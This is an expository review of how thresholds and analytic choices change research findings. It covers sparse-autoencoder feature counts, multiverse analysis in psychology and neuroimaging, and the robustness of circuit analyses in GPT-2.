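Comparisons between layers depend less on the cutoff, except in the first few layers. Sun and colleagues counted dense features at cutoffs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The share of features that were dense was steady from layer 5 to layer 23 at all four cutoffs, but in the first few layers it spiked at 5% and 10% and not at 20% or 30%. They attribute the spikes to variation in SAE training, although the features involved are mostly from the meaningful-word category. When they compared the directions that dense features span in different layers, early, middle and late layers formed separate groups at both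 10% and 20%, more clearly at 20%.

### Stable features

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. Feature $i$, with decoder direction $e_i$, has a match in another SAE if any direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Its reappearance rate is

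$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

They call a feature stable if this rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They made the same measurement for other types of SAE. The table shows SAEs with about 60 active features per token, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE for several sparsity levels at once.

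| SAE type | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

A cosine of 0.7 means that two directions are about 46 degrees apart. That is much closer than chance would produce: in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. But a threshold of 0.5 would also rule out chance, and 0.7 isn't a sharp boundary between same and different features.

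Gerasimov and colleagues therefore repeated the count at a range of thresholds. Stricter matching necessarily lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every SAE type, but the order of the types didn't change. ReLU SAEs remained the most stable, followed by JumpReLU and then by TopK and BatchTopK, which stayed almost identical. Over a wide range of thresholds, SAEs for the trained GPT-2 also kept a large stable group, while SAEs for a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable features. Detection scores could be high for both, so explanations alone would not have shown that one model had random weights.

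The percentages are less dependable. In a comparison across models and layers, the same study reports a stable share of 44.7% for what appears to be the same TopK setup. That is 7.5 points lower than in the table, a difference about three quarters the size of the 9.8-point gap between TopK and JumpReLU.

The number of SAEs also affects which features count as stable. Suppose a feature has a true reappearance probability of 90%, so it should not count as stable. With 95 comparisons, it needs at least 91 matches to pass, which has a 3% chance of happening. With 20 comparisons, it needs at least 19, and the chance rises to 39%. Gerasimov and colleagues used 21 SAEs per layer to compare GPT-2's layers, so the shares of stable features in that comparison probably include more borderline features.

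Which layer ranks as more stable can also depend on whether a researcher counts stable or unstable features. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 has fewer unstable features than layer 7 (1.3% against 4.2%), but it also has fewer stable ones (56.3% against 65.3%). Unstable features also fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so a study that first discards rare features will probably report a higher stable share for the same SAE.

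### Matching features across SAE sizes

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for the same features in SAEs of different sizes. Their theory is that language models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a text into a single vector. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features.

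At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their activations instead of the cosine between their directions. In another check, they replaced the small SAE with one that has more active features per text.

| Matched by | Active features in the small SAE | Gemini | Nemotron |
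|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Activation | 32 | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Direction | 128 | 58.7% | 63.6% |

Most features persist in every row, as the theory predicts, but either change reverses the order of the two models. Chance differences in training probably don't explain the reversal, at least for Gemini, whose figure changed by only 0.1 points when the small SAE was trained from another random seed. A paper could have reported that Gemini's features are more persistent if it matched by direction alone, or less persistent if it matched by activation.

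Peng and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 for both kinds of matching. Whether a lower threshold increases or reduces the number of pairs depends on how they pair features. Their main rule finds the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs between two SAEs, so lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of pairs. A second rule accepts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold. Under this rule, lowering the threshold adds possible pairs but also rules out existing ones when their features gain other partners, so the count can fall.

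Gerasimov and colleagues let several features share one match, but found nearly the same set of matched features when they required one-to-one pairs. Thresholds can matter much more. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs by activation, they found about 11,000 shared features (8% of each SAE) at a threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5.

### Single-token features

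In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Seonglae Cho and colleagues count features that respond to one word and its variants. They apply three rules to a list of each feature's top activating tokens. The gap between the strongest and second-strongest activations must be at least 30% of the strongest. One word must fill at least 60% of the list, a measure they call purity. The token must be a complete word, not a fragment.

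In GPT-2 small, 219 features passed with lists of five tokens, 171 with seven and 164 with ten. List length doesn't affect the gap, which depends only on the two strongest activations, so the decline should come from the purity rule. Some of the decline may be due to rounding, because a word needs three places out of five to reach 60%, but five out of seven (71%).

Cho and colleagues use lists of 20 tokens for their main results and count 364 features. That count comes from an earlier export of Neuronpedia's data and the other three from a later one, and they warn that the two sets are not on a common scale. The counts therefore don't show what a list of 20 would give on the newer data, or whether the count would rise again after ten.

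They also varied the rules. The last column of the table shows the average cosine similarity between the decoder directions of single-token features, divided by the same average for the remaining features.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Features | Similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.40 | No | 12,847 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | No | 7,171 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 2.8 |
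| 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 4,227 | 3.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 364 | 4.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Yes | 148 | 5.2 |

The loosest rules find 87 times as many features as the strictest, but single-token features have more similar directions than other features in every row. The complete-word rule alone removes 91% of the features that pass the other two. This rule is also the most debatable, because a feature that fires only on the fragment "ization" still responds to a single token.

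Cho and colleagues also compare models, but this result is less certain. They report that single-token features get rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 small figure divides the 364 single-token features from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features of one layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12%. The Gemma figures may use a different denominator. Cho and colleagues give 0.50% for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B alone, so dividing the total from all layers by the number of features in one layer would give at least 0.50%, not 0.47%. If both Gemma figures are shares of all features, GPT-2 small has the lowest share, and the trend disappears.

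The detection method matters even more when Cho and colleagues compare SAE collections. By the three rules, single-token features are 46 times as common in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the near-absence in Llama Scope to a conversion after training, which replaced TopK with a fixed threshold and changed the distribution of activations. They built a second detector that ignores activations and compares each feature's decoder direction with the model's token vectors. It found 2,872 single-token features in Llama Scope, or 0.27% of all features, and each fired on its token at least once in a test. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, 0.26% to 0.96% of the features in each layer were single-token by this method, so the gap is at most about fourfold.

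However, the second detector's quantile cutoff limits how far SAEs can differ. It accepts only features whose gap is in the top 1% of their layer, so it can accept at most 1% of the features in any layer. Cho and colleagues used it on eight SAEs of different types for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. It accepted between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in six of them, and Cho and colleagues concluded that the activation function makes little difference. All six are just below the 1% limit, so a fixed cutoff might have shown large differences between them.

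## Multiverse analysis in psychology and neuroscience

Arbitrary cutoffs are an older problem in psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) compared how roughly 30 articles in one journal handled unusually fast or slow reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others discarded those faster than 300, and the upper limit ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these limits is clearly wrong, so a researcher can try several and justify whichever gives the best result.

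### How flexibility produces false positives

Psychologists usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which should limit false positives to 5%. That limit holds only if the researcher runs a single test and would have run the same one whatever the data looked like.

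For each kind of flexibility, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant. Each experiment started with 20 people per condition.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
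| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

If the four kinds of flexibility produced false positives independently, the combined rate would be about 36%. The simulated rate is much higher, at 60.7%, because the choices can be combined. A researcher who can drop a condition can do so with either outcome measure, with or without gender in the analysis, and at either sample size. The simulated rate applies to someone who tries every combination and reports any significant result, so it does not estimate how many published findings are false.

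Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that accepted methods could support the impossible claim that hearing a song makes people younger. They reported that, among 20 students, those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040). They had actually tested 34 students, dropped a third song, checked the results after about every ten participants, and chosen the father's age as a control variable from a long list of questions. Without that control variable, the p-value was 0.33.

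Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that false positives can become more likely even when a researcher runs only one test. A researcher who fixes the analytic choices $\phi$ before seeing the data $y$ computes the test statistic $T(y; \phi)$, while one who makes them after seeing the data computes $T(y; \phi(y))$. In the second case, different data would have led to a different test, so the false positive rate is no longer limited to 5%.

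One of their examples is a study that reported that women were three times as likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which it defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. A similar study, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out all other days. If the women in the first study had worn a lot of red in the first few days of the cycle, the researchers could have excluded those days by following the second study's convention, and that might have seemed the only correct choice.

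The red-clothing researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and used the standard definition of peak fertility. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not searching for significance, but point out that one hypothesis can fit many results. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would have supported the theory. Their argument depends on what the researchers would have done with other data, which nobody can check. They admit that this can seem unfair, but a p-value also depends on data that could have occurred but didn't.

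### Running every reasonable analysis

In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. Each version, called a specification, is one complete set of analytic choices. This method doesn't require guessing what researchers would have done.

Steegen et al. demonstrated this on the study by Kristina Durante and colleagues that compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25. The study had reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value for this difference was 0.012 in a first sample of 275 women and 0.004 in a second sample of 502.

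The analysis begins with a list of choices and the reasonable options for each. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, who would presumably accept them as reasonable.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | Five pairs of ranges, such as days 7–14 against 17–25, or 9–17 against all other days |
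| How to predict a woman's next period | From the length of her last cycle, from her usual cycle length, or from her own estimate of the date (second sample only) |
| Where to put women who are dating one partner | With single women, with women in relationships, or in neither group |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles | No, yes by calculated length, or yes by reported length |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | No or yes |

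Crossing the options gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations for the second sample. Sixty of them are inconsistent, for example because they exclude women by reported cycle length but predict the next period from calculated length. Removing these leaves 210. The first sample has one fewer option for predicting the next period, so it has 180 combinations, or 120 after removing the inconsistent ones.

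Steegen et al. then built a separate data set for each combination and ran the original test on all of them.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first sample | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second sample | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
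| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

In the first sample, only seven of the 120 results were significant, including the published one, and the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Steegen et al. conclude that this effect is too fragile to take seriously. In the second sample, p-values for religiosity ran from below 0.005 to 0.85, and they recommend reserving judgment, because a high p-value reflects uncertainty and doesn't show that there is no effect.

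The last step is to find out which choices the result depends on. Steegen et al. print a grid of p-values for every combination of choices. For religiosity in the second sample, the classification of dating women makes a large difference. At least 42 of 70 specifications are significant when these women count as single, as in the original study, but at most 12 of 70 are when they count as being in a relationship. The classification was unclear because the questionnaire offered "dating or involved with only one partner" as a single answer. A clearer question would have removed this choice and reduced the two multiverses to 40 and 70 specifications, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. Better theory can also do this, for instance by establishing which days of the cycle are fertile.

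In preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This would have ensured that Durante and colleagues did not choose the fertile days to suit their data, but it would not have revealed that other definitions used in the same field gave different answers.

### Testing all the specifications together

The 88 significant results for religiosity, out of 210 tests, are weaker evidence than 88 independent results would be, because the 210 data sets contain mostly the same women. If there were no effect, about 5% of the tests, or 10 to 11, would be significant on average. But if the fertile single women in the sample happened to be unusually unreligious, dozens of specifications would give significant results because of that one coincidence.

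Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) returned to this problem in *Specification curve analysis*. Like Steegen et al., they run all reasonable specifications. They plot the estimated effects in order of size, mark the choices behind each estimate underneath, and then test the whole set at once. *Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), which presents software for multiverse analysis, explains that the test compares the real results with results from shuffled data.

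For a study of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier, a researcher would shuffle the names among the storms. This breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else about the data as it was. The researcher runs every specification on the shuffled data, records a summary such as the number of significant results, and repeats the process many times. If $S$ is the summary for the real data and $S_1, \dots, S_B$ are the summaries for $B$ shuffles, then

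$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } S_b \ge S}{B}$$

Each shuffled dataset is analyzed with the same specifications, so the comparison accounts for their overlap. Suppose 88 of 210 specifications are significant in the real data, and at least 88 are significant in 8% of the shuffled datasets. The joint p-value is then 0.08, which is weak evidence despite the large count.

*Specification curve analysis* applies the method to three findings from two papers, one on hurricane names and one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

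A low p-value from the joint test is evidence that the variable matters in at least some specifications, but it doesn't show which specifications are right or how large the effect is. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, mention the concern that the hypothesis the test addresses may not be the one readers have in mind.

### Thresholds in brain imaging and medicine

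Brain-imaging studies involve many more choices than questionnaire studies. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers correct the images for head movement, smooth them, fit a statistical model to each voxel, and then choose a threshold for calling a voxel active.

In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams used their own methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams made identical choices. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five, so a reader's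 conclusion about those five would have depended on which team published.

Some teams reached different verdicts even though their maps of brain activity were highly correlated, so part of the disagreement came from the later steps that turned each map into a yes or no. The design can't separate the causes cleanly, because each team chose a whole set of methods and nobody tested the options in systematic combinations. For example, teams with smoother images reported significant results more often, but they may also have differed in other ways.

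*Cluster Failure* (2016), by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson, tested one threshold more directly. Many fMRI studies look for clusters, groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass an initial threshold, and then test whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. Eklund and colleagues analysed resting-state scans of 499 healthy people as if they came from an experiment and compared randomly chosen groups, so any significant result was false by design. They ran about three million such analyses with the most common software packages.

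The false-positive rate should have been 5%. With an initial threshold of p = 0.01, it was often far higher, reaching about 70% in the worst cases. With the stricter threshold of p = 0.001, it was much closer to 5%, though often still above it. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real scans it extends further, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software calculated, especially when a loose threshold lets more voxels in. A test based on shuffling the data doesn't need this assumption, and its false-positive rate mostly stayed near 5%.

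Other researchers treat the brain as a network and count two regions as connected if their activity is correlated strongly enough. In a 2015 paper in *NeuroImage*, Kathleen Garrison and colleagues computed network measures from a large set of resting scans at many thresholds and compared the results by sex and age. When the threshold was a fixed correlation, the measures were unstable, and a difference between two groups could change direction. Results were more stable when they kept a fixed proportion of all connections, starting with the strongest.

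A fixed correlation threshold can keep different numbers of connections in two groups. Suppose correlations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups, but average 0.30 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A threshold of 0.4 keeps 25% of the possible connections in the first group and 16% in the second. Many network measures depend on the number of connections, so the groups will differ on them even if their networks are organised in the same way. Keeping a fixed proportion of connections removes the difference in number, but it also includes weaker connections in the group with weaker correlations, and these are more likely to be noise.

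Thresholds also discard information. In *The Cost of Dichotomising Continuous Variables*, published in 2006, the medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston warn that splitting a variable at its median costs as much statistical power as throwing away a third of the data. For a normally distributed variable that has a correlation of $r$ with some outcome, the correlation after a split is

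$$r_{\text{split}} = r \, \frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of people above the cutoff $c$ and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve there. At the median this is $0.80r$. The sample size needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to $1/r^2$, so the split data are worth about 64% of the original sample. If the cutoff separates the top 10% from everyone else, they are worth only 34%.

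Altman and Royston also warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the lowest p-value, which makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the difference between the groups. A multiverse analysis exposes this selection because it reports the results for all the cutoffs, but it doesn't recover the information that every cutoff loses. All 210 specifications in the fertility study divide women into high and low fertility, although the chance of conception changes gradually over the cycle. Steegen et al. kept the split because Durante and colleagues had used it in most of their analyses.

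### When the options are not equivalent

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) makes the main criticism of multiverse analysis, which is that a spread of results is evidence of fragility only if the options are interchangeable. If one option is better than another, the worse one adds variation that is not evidence about the finding. With Eklund's two cluster thresholds, for instance, a result that was significant at 0.01 but not at 0.001 would often be a false positive from the looser threshold.

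Options can differ in how well they measure something. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's multiverse analysis of technology use and adolescent well-being included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that is signal, and Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that it is 0.14 for a single item from one 25-item questionnaire, compared with 0.80 for the full version. Observed correlations are proportional to the square root of reliability, so a single item would show a correlation about 42% as large as the full questionnaire would.

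Options can also differ in precision. In another study, different rules for excluding participants left samples of 114 to 300 people, and the standard error would be about 1.6 times as large with the smallest sample as with the largest. Options that adjust for different variables may estimate different effects.

Unjustified options become a bigger problem when a multiverse analysis crosses its choices, because a specification is fully justified only if every option in it is. If five choices have two options each and only one option per choice is justified, only one of the 32 specifications is fully justified. With three options per choice, only one of 243 is.

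Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data for 300 people in which inflammation raises depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20 in standardised units. Four blood markers measure inflammation, three moderately well and one badly. They used every combination of 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which made 1,216 specifications.

The median estimate of inflammation's effect on depression was 0.01, estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and only 27% were significant. A researcher who relied on the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression. A major reason was that half of the 16 sets of control variables included fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something has to account for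 their tiredness. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that partly or wholly cancels the real effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before crossing them. Researchers should cross options they have good reason to consider equivalent, use only the better option where one is clearly better, and run a separate multiverse for each option if they can't tell. For the simulated study, this left two multiverses of six specifications each, one with fatigue and one without. Each crosses two combined measures of inflammation with three outlier cutoffs. Del Giudice and Gangestad treat the cutoffs as equivalent because all three left between 283 and 289 people in the sample.

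The simulation shows that a carelessly designed multiverse analysis can hide a real effect, but Del Giudice and Gangestad deliberately designed the full version that way. Reducing 1,216 estimates to a median also did much to hide the effect. They acknowledge that most researchers who looked at the specification curve would notice that the sign of the effect depends on fatigue.

Rohrer and colleagues reply that the criticism applies only to some uses of a multiverse. (Gelman also co-wrote Steegen et al.) If the aim is to criticise a published study, the relevant specifications are those the original researchers might plausibly have used, whether or not they are equally good. Steegen et al. therefore borrowed options from Durante's own papers. If the aim is to estimate an effect, Rohrer and colleagues largely agree with the critics. All the specifications then have to address the same question,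 and they cite a reanalysis of a large political science multiverse in which the unjustified models had produced much of the variation.

They doubt that sorting choices into equivalent and non-equivalent will settle many disputes. Social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so uncertain cases like fatigue may be the most common kind. Without preregistration, researchers could also decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their conclusion. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must publish evidence or theoretical reasons for each decision, which readers can then dispute.

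Orben and Przybylski concluded from three large surveys that the association between technology use and well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues ran their own specification curve analysis on the same surveys with different analytic choices, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn against reading the share of significant specifications as the probability that an effect is real. The share depends on which options are included. If Steegen et al. had left out the option that counts women who are dating as being in a relationship, the share for religiosity would have been about 55% instead of 42%, from the same data.

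### Finding the choice that matters most

A grid of p-values is readable for 210 specifications but not for thousands. Researchers therefore often fit a regression that predicts each specification's result from its choices, and treat the coefficients as measures of importance. An ordinary regression assumes that each choice has the same effect regardless of the other choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly, and proposes a method called DECIDE that doesn't require it.

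DECIDE compares specifications that differ in only one choice. To measure the importance of choice $i$, it holds all the other choices fixed at some combination $b$, computes the variance of the results across the options for $i$, and averages this variance over every possible $b$:

$$\text{importance}(i) = \operatorname*{mean}_{b} \; \operatorname*{Var}_{j} \, f(j, b)$$

Here $f(j, b)$ is the result with option $j$ for choice $i$. In an example with three two-way choices, switching either of the first two always changes the result by 5 points, but whether it goes up or down depends on which option is used for the other. Switching the third always changes the result by 4 points in the same direction. The regression gives the first two an importance of zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. DECIDE correctly ranks them above the third.

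A second score measures how much of a choice's importance remains after averaging over all the other choices. If little remains, the choice matters mainly in combination with others. Rewolinski and colleagues report these values for the fertility study, with voting as the outcome:

| Choice | Importance | Share that doesn't depend on other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship status | 0.089 | 88% |
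| Fertile days | 0.087 | 64% |
| Predicting the next period | 0.041 | 27% |
| Excluding irregular cycles | 0.028 | 44% |
| Excluding unsure women | 0.008 | 70% |

Steegen et al. had seen no consistent pattern in their grid of p-values for voting. The regression ranked the same two choices first but barely separated the other three.

The difference between the methods is larger for the hurricane study, which has seven choices and 1,728 specifications. DECIDE ranks whether to take the logarithm of storm damage as the third most important choice, while the regression ranks it last. Almost none of the choice's importance (0.1%) remains after averaging over the other choices. The regression also fits the hurricane results poorly, explaining about half of their variance.

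Nobody knows the true importance of each choice in a real study, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether the rankings stay the same when one choice is fixed at a single option. In the fertility study, the average rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 for DECIDE, 0.65 for regression, and 0.88 for an existing method based on random forests, which can also capture combinations of choices. In the hurricane study, the correlations were 0.86, 0.69, and 0.85. DECIDE's rankings were clearly more stable than those from simple regression but barely more stable than those from random forests, although DECIDE is much faster on large multiverses. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a method could score well even if its rankings were wrong.

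In the form used here, DECIDE's scores correspond to Sobol' indices, an established measure of how much each model input contributes to variation in the output. DECIDE also allows other summaries, such as the largest change a choice can cause. In a simulated multiverse of 4,096 specifications, one of twelve choices had no effect in most specifications but lowered accuracy by 30 points in 32 of them. That choice ranked last by average importance and first by largest change.

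The scores depend on the options that researchers include, and computing them requires the result of every specification, which may be impractical if each one takes hours to run. Researchers also can't use the scores to determine whether two options are equivalent. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, adjusting for fatigue would probably get one of the highest scores. Researchers would then have reason to think hard about fatigue, but they would still need to know whether it is a cause or a consequence of depression.

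## Multiverse analysis applied to neural networks

Machine-learning researchers first used multiverse analysis to study how training choices affect a model's performance. Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, extended it to networks' internal representations. They trained networks under many combinations of settings and compared the shapes of the resulting representations. Their method for measuring how much each setting matters is similar to the one DECIDE later used for specifications.

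Interpretability researchers have so far used multiverse analysis mostly to study circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Finding one requires many choices, including a cutoff for how much of the network to keep.

### One circuit, many scores

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting those activations so that they carry no information about the sentence. They then check how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains:

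$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{preference for Mary, circuit only}}{\text{preference for Mary, full model}} \times 100\%$$

The circuit's discoverers reported a faithfulness score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The score fell when they overwrote activations with values from another sentence instead of an average over many sentences, and when they ablated at every word instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. They also compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same.

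Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Averaging percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

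Different ablation methods can measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network built by hand, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same in every input. Overwriting that connection with values from another input leaves the positions intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but overwriting it with zeros destroys them, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Whether it should be included depends on whether working out word positions is part of the task. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

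### Changing only the pruning cutoff

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, kept the method fixed and varied the cutoffs. The starting point is an attribution graph, which shows how features in a model influence each other and the output on one prompt. These graphs are too large to read, so researchers keep only the nodes and connections that account for a chosen share of the total influence. Parekh pruned each graph with several pairs of cutoffs and recorded how often each connection survived:

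$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep connection } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

Connections with a score of 1 form a consensus circuit. Across nine settings, pairs of circuits for the same Gemma 2 2B prompt shared on average only a third of the connections found in either circuit.

Consensus means little if the settings are nested. When Parekh used three pairs of cutoffs that became looser together, everything that survived the strictest pair also survived the others. The consensus was therefore identical to a single setting's circuit on all 50 Gemma prompts, and adding more looser settings would not have changed it. Loosening one cutoff while tightening the other avoids this. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting's circuit on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

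The consensus circuit also seems to contain parts that affect the model's output. Replacing its nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer almost three times as much as doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen nodes. On 44 of the 50 prompts, however, some single setting produced a circuit that retained a larger share of influence, though nobody could have known in advance which setting that would be.

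*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several search settings at once and found 125 circuits for another GPT-2 task, comparing numbers. Together, the circuits included only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits can therefore differ and still come from the same small part of the network, so a researcher might make a reliable claim about that part even if no single circuit is reliable.

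### 15,840 specifications for one task

A pre-registered study from August 2026 tested claims of this broader kind, using GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary. It converted each circuit into a short statement of the circuit's size and the layers the behaviour mainly depends on. Published code applied fixed rules, so the conversion did not depend on interpretation by a person or language model. The practical question was whether two competent analysts would write the same statement in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

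The study crossed seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a claim. Its main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. If $p_c$ is the share of specifications that lead to claim $c$, then for a large multiverse

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

The flip rate is 0 if every specification gives the same claim, 50% if two claims are equally common, and 75% if four are. Here it was 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The two most common claims placed the behaviour in early layers and in late layers. The most common claim came from only 41.1% of specifications, so an analyst who chose one specification at random would probably have reached a different claim.

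To find out which choices mattered, the study counted only pairs of specifications that agree on one choice.

| Choice held fixed | What it determines | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation | What replaces activations outside the circuit | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | What the search tries to preserve | 0.702 | 0.030 |
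| Threshold | The cutoff in the rule that sets circuit size | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corruption | How to alter sentences for comparison | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Random seed | Chance in the procedure | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The seven reductions add up to 0.254. If each choice had a separate effect, they would add up to the full 0.732, because fixing all seven leaves a single specification and so no disagreement. About two thirds of the disagreement seems to come from combinations of choices, although the missing specifications make this split approximate. An ablation study that changed one choice at a time from a single default could easily have missed most of the effect of these combinations.

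The table also shows that 70% of pairs disagree even when both specifications use the same ablation, so differences between kinds of ablation can't explain all of the disagreement. Disagreement between different kinds of ablation need not be a sign of fragility, because they can measure different things, as the hand-built network showed.

### What circuit size does to the flip rate

The threshold has a small effect in the table, but the circuits it produces range from 10 connections to 10,000, because the same threshold can be easy to meet under one metric and hard under another. When the study compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, a much larger drop than from fixing any one of the seven choices.

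This doesn't mean that size causes the other 46 percentage points, because size is itself a result of the choices. Specifications that produce circuits of the same size probably share other choices, such as the metric, so comparing them holds some of those choices partly fixed too. The simulated depression study had a similar problem with fatigue, where adjusting for a consequence changed the estimate.

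The 27.5% is also an average across circuits of very different sizes. Among the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all those of the same size led to the same claim. Without these circuits, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%.

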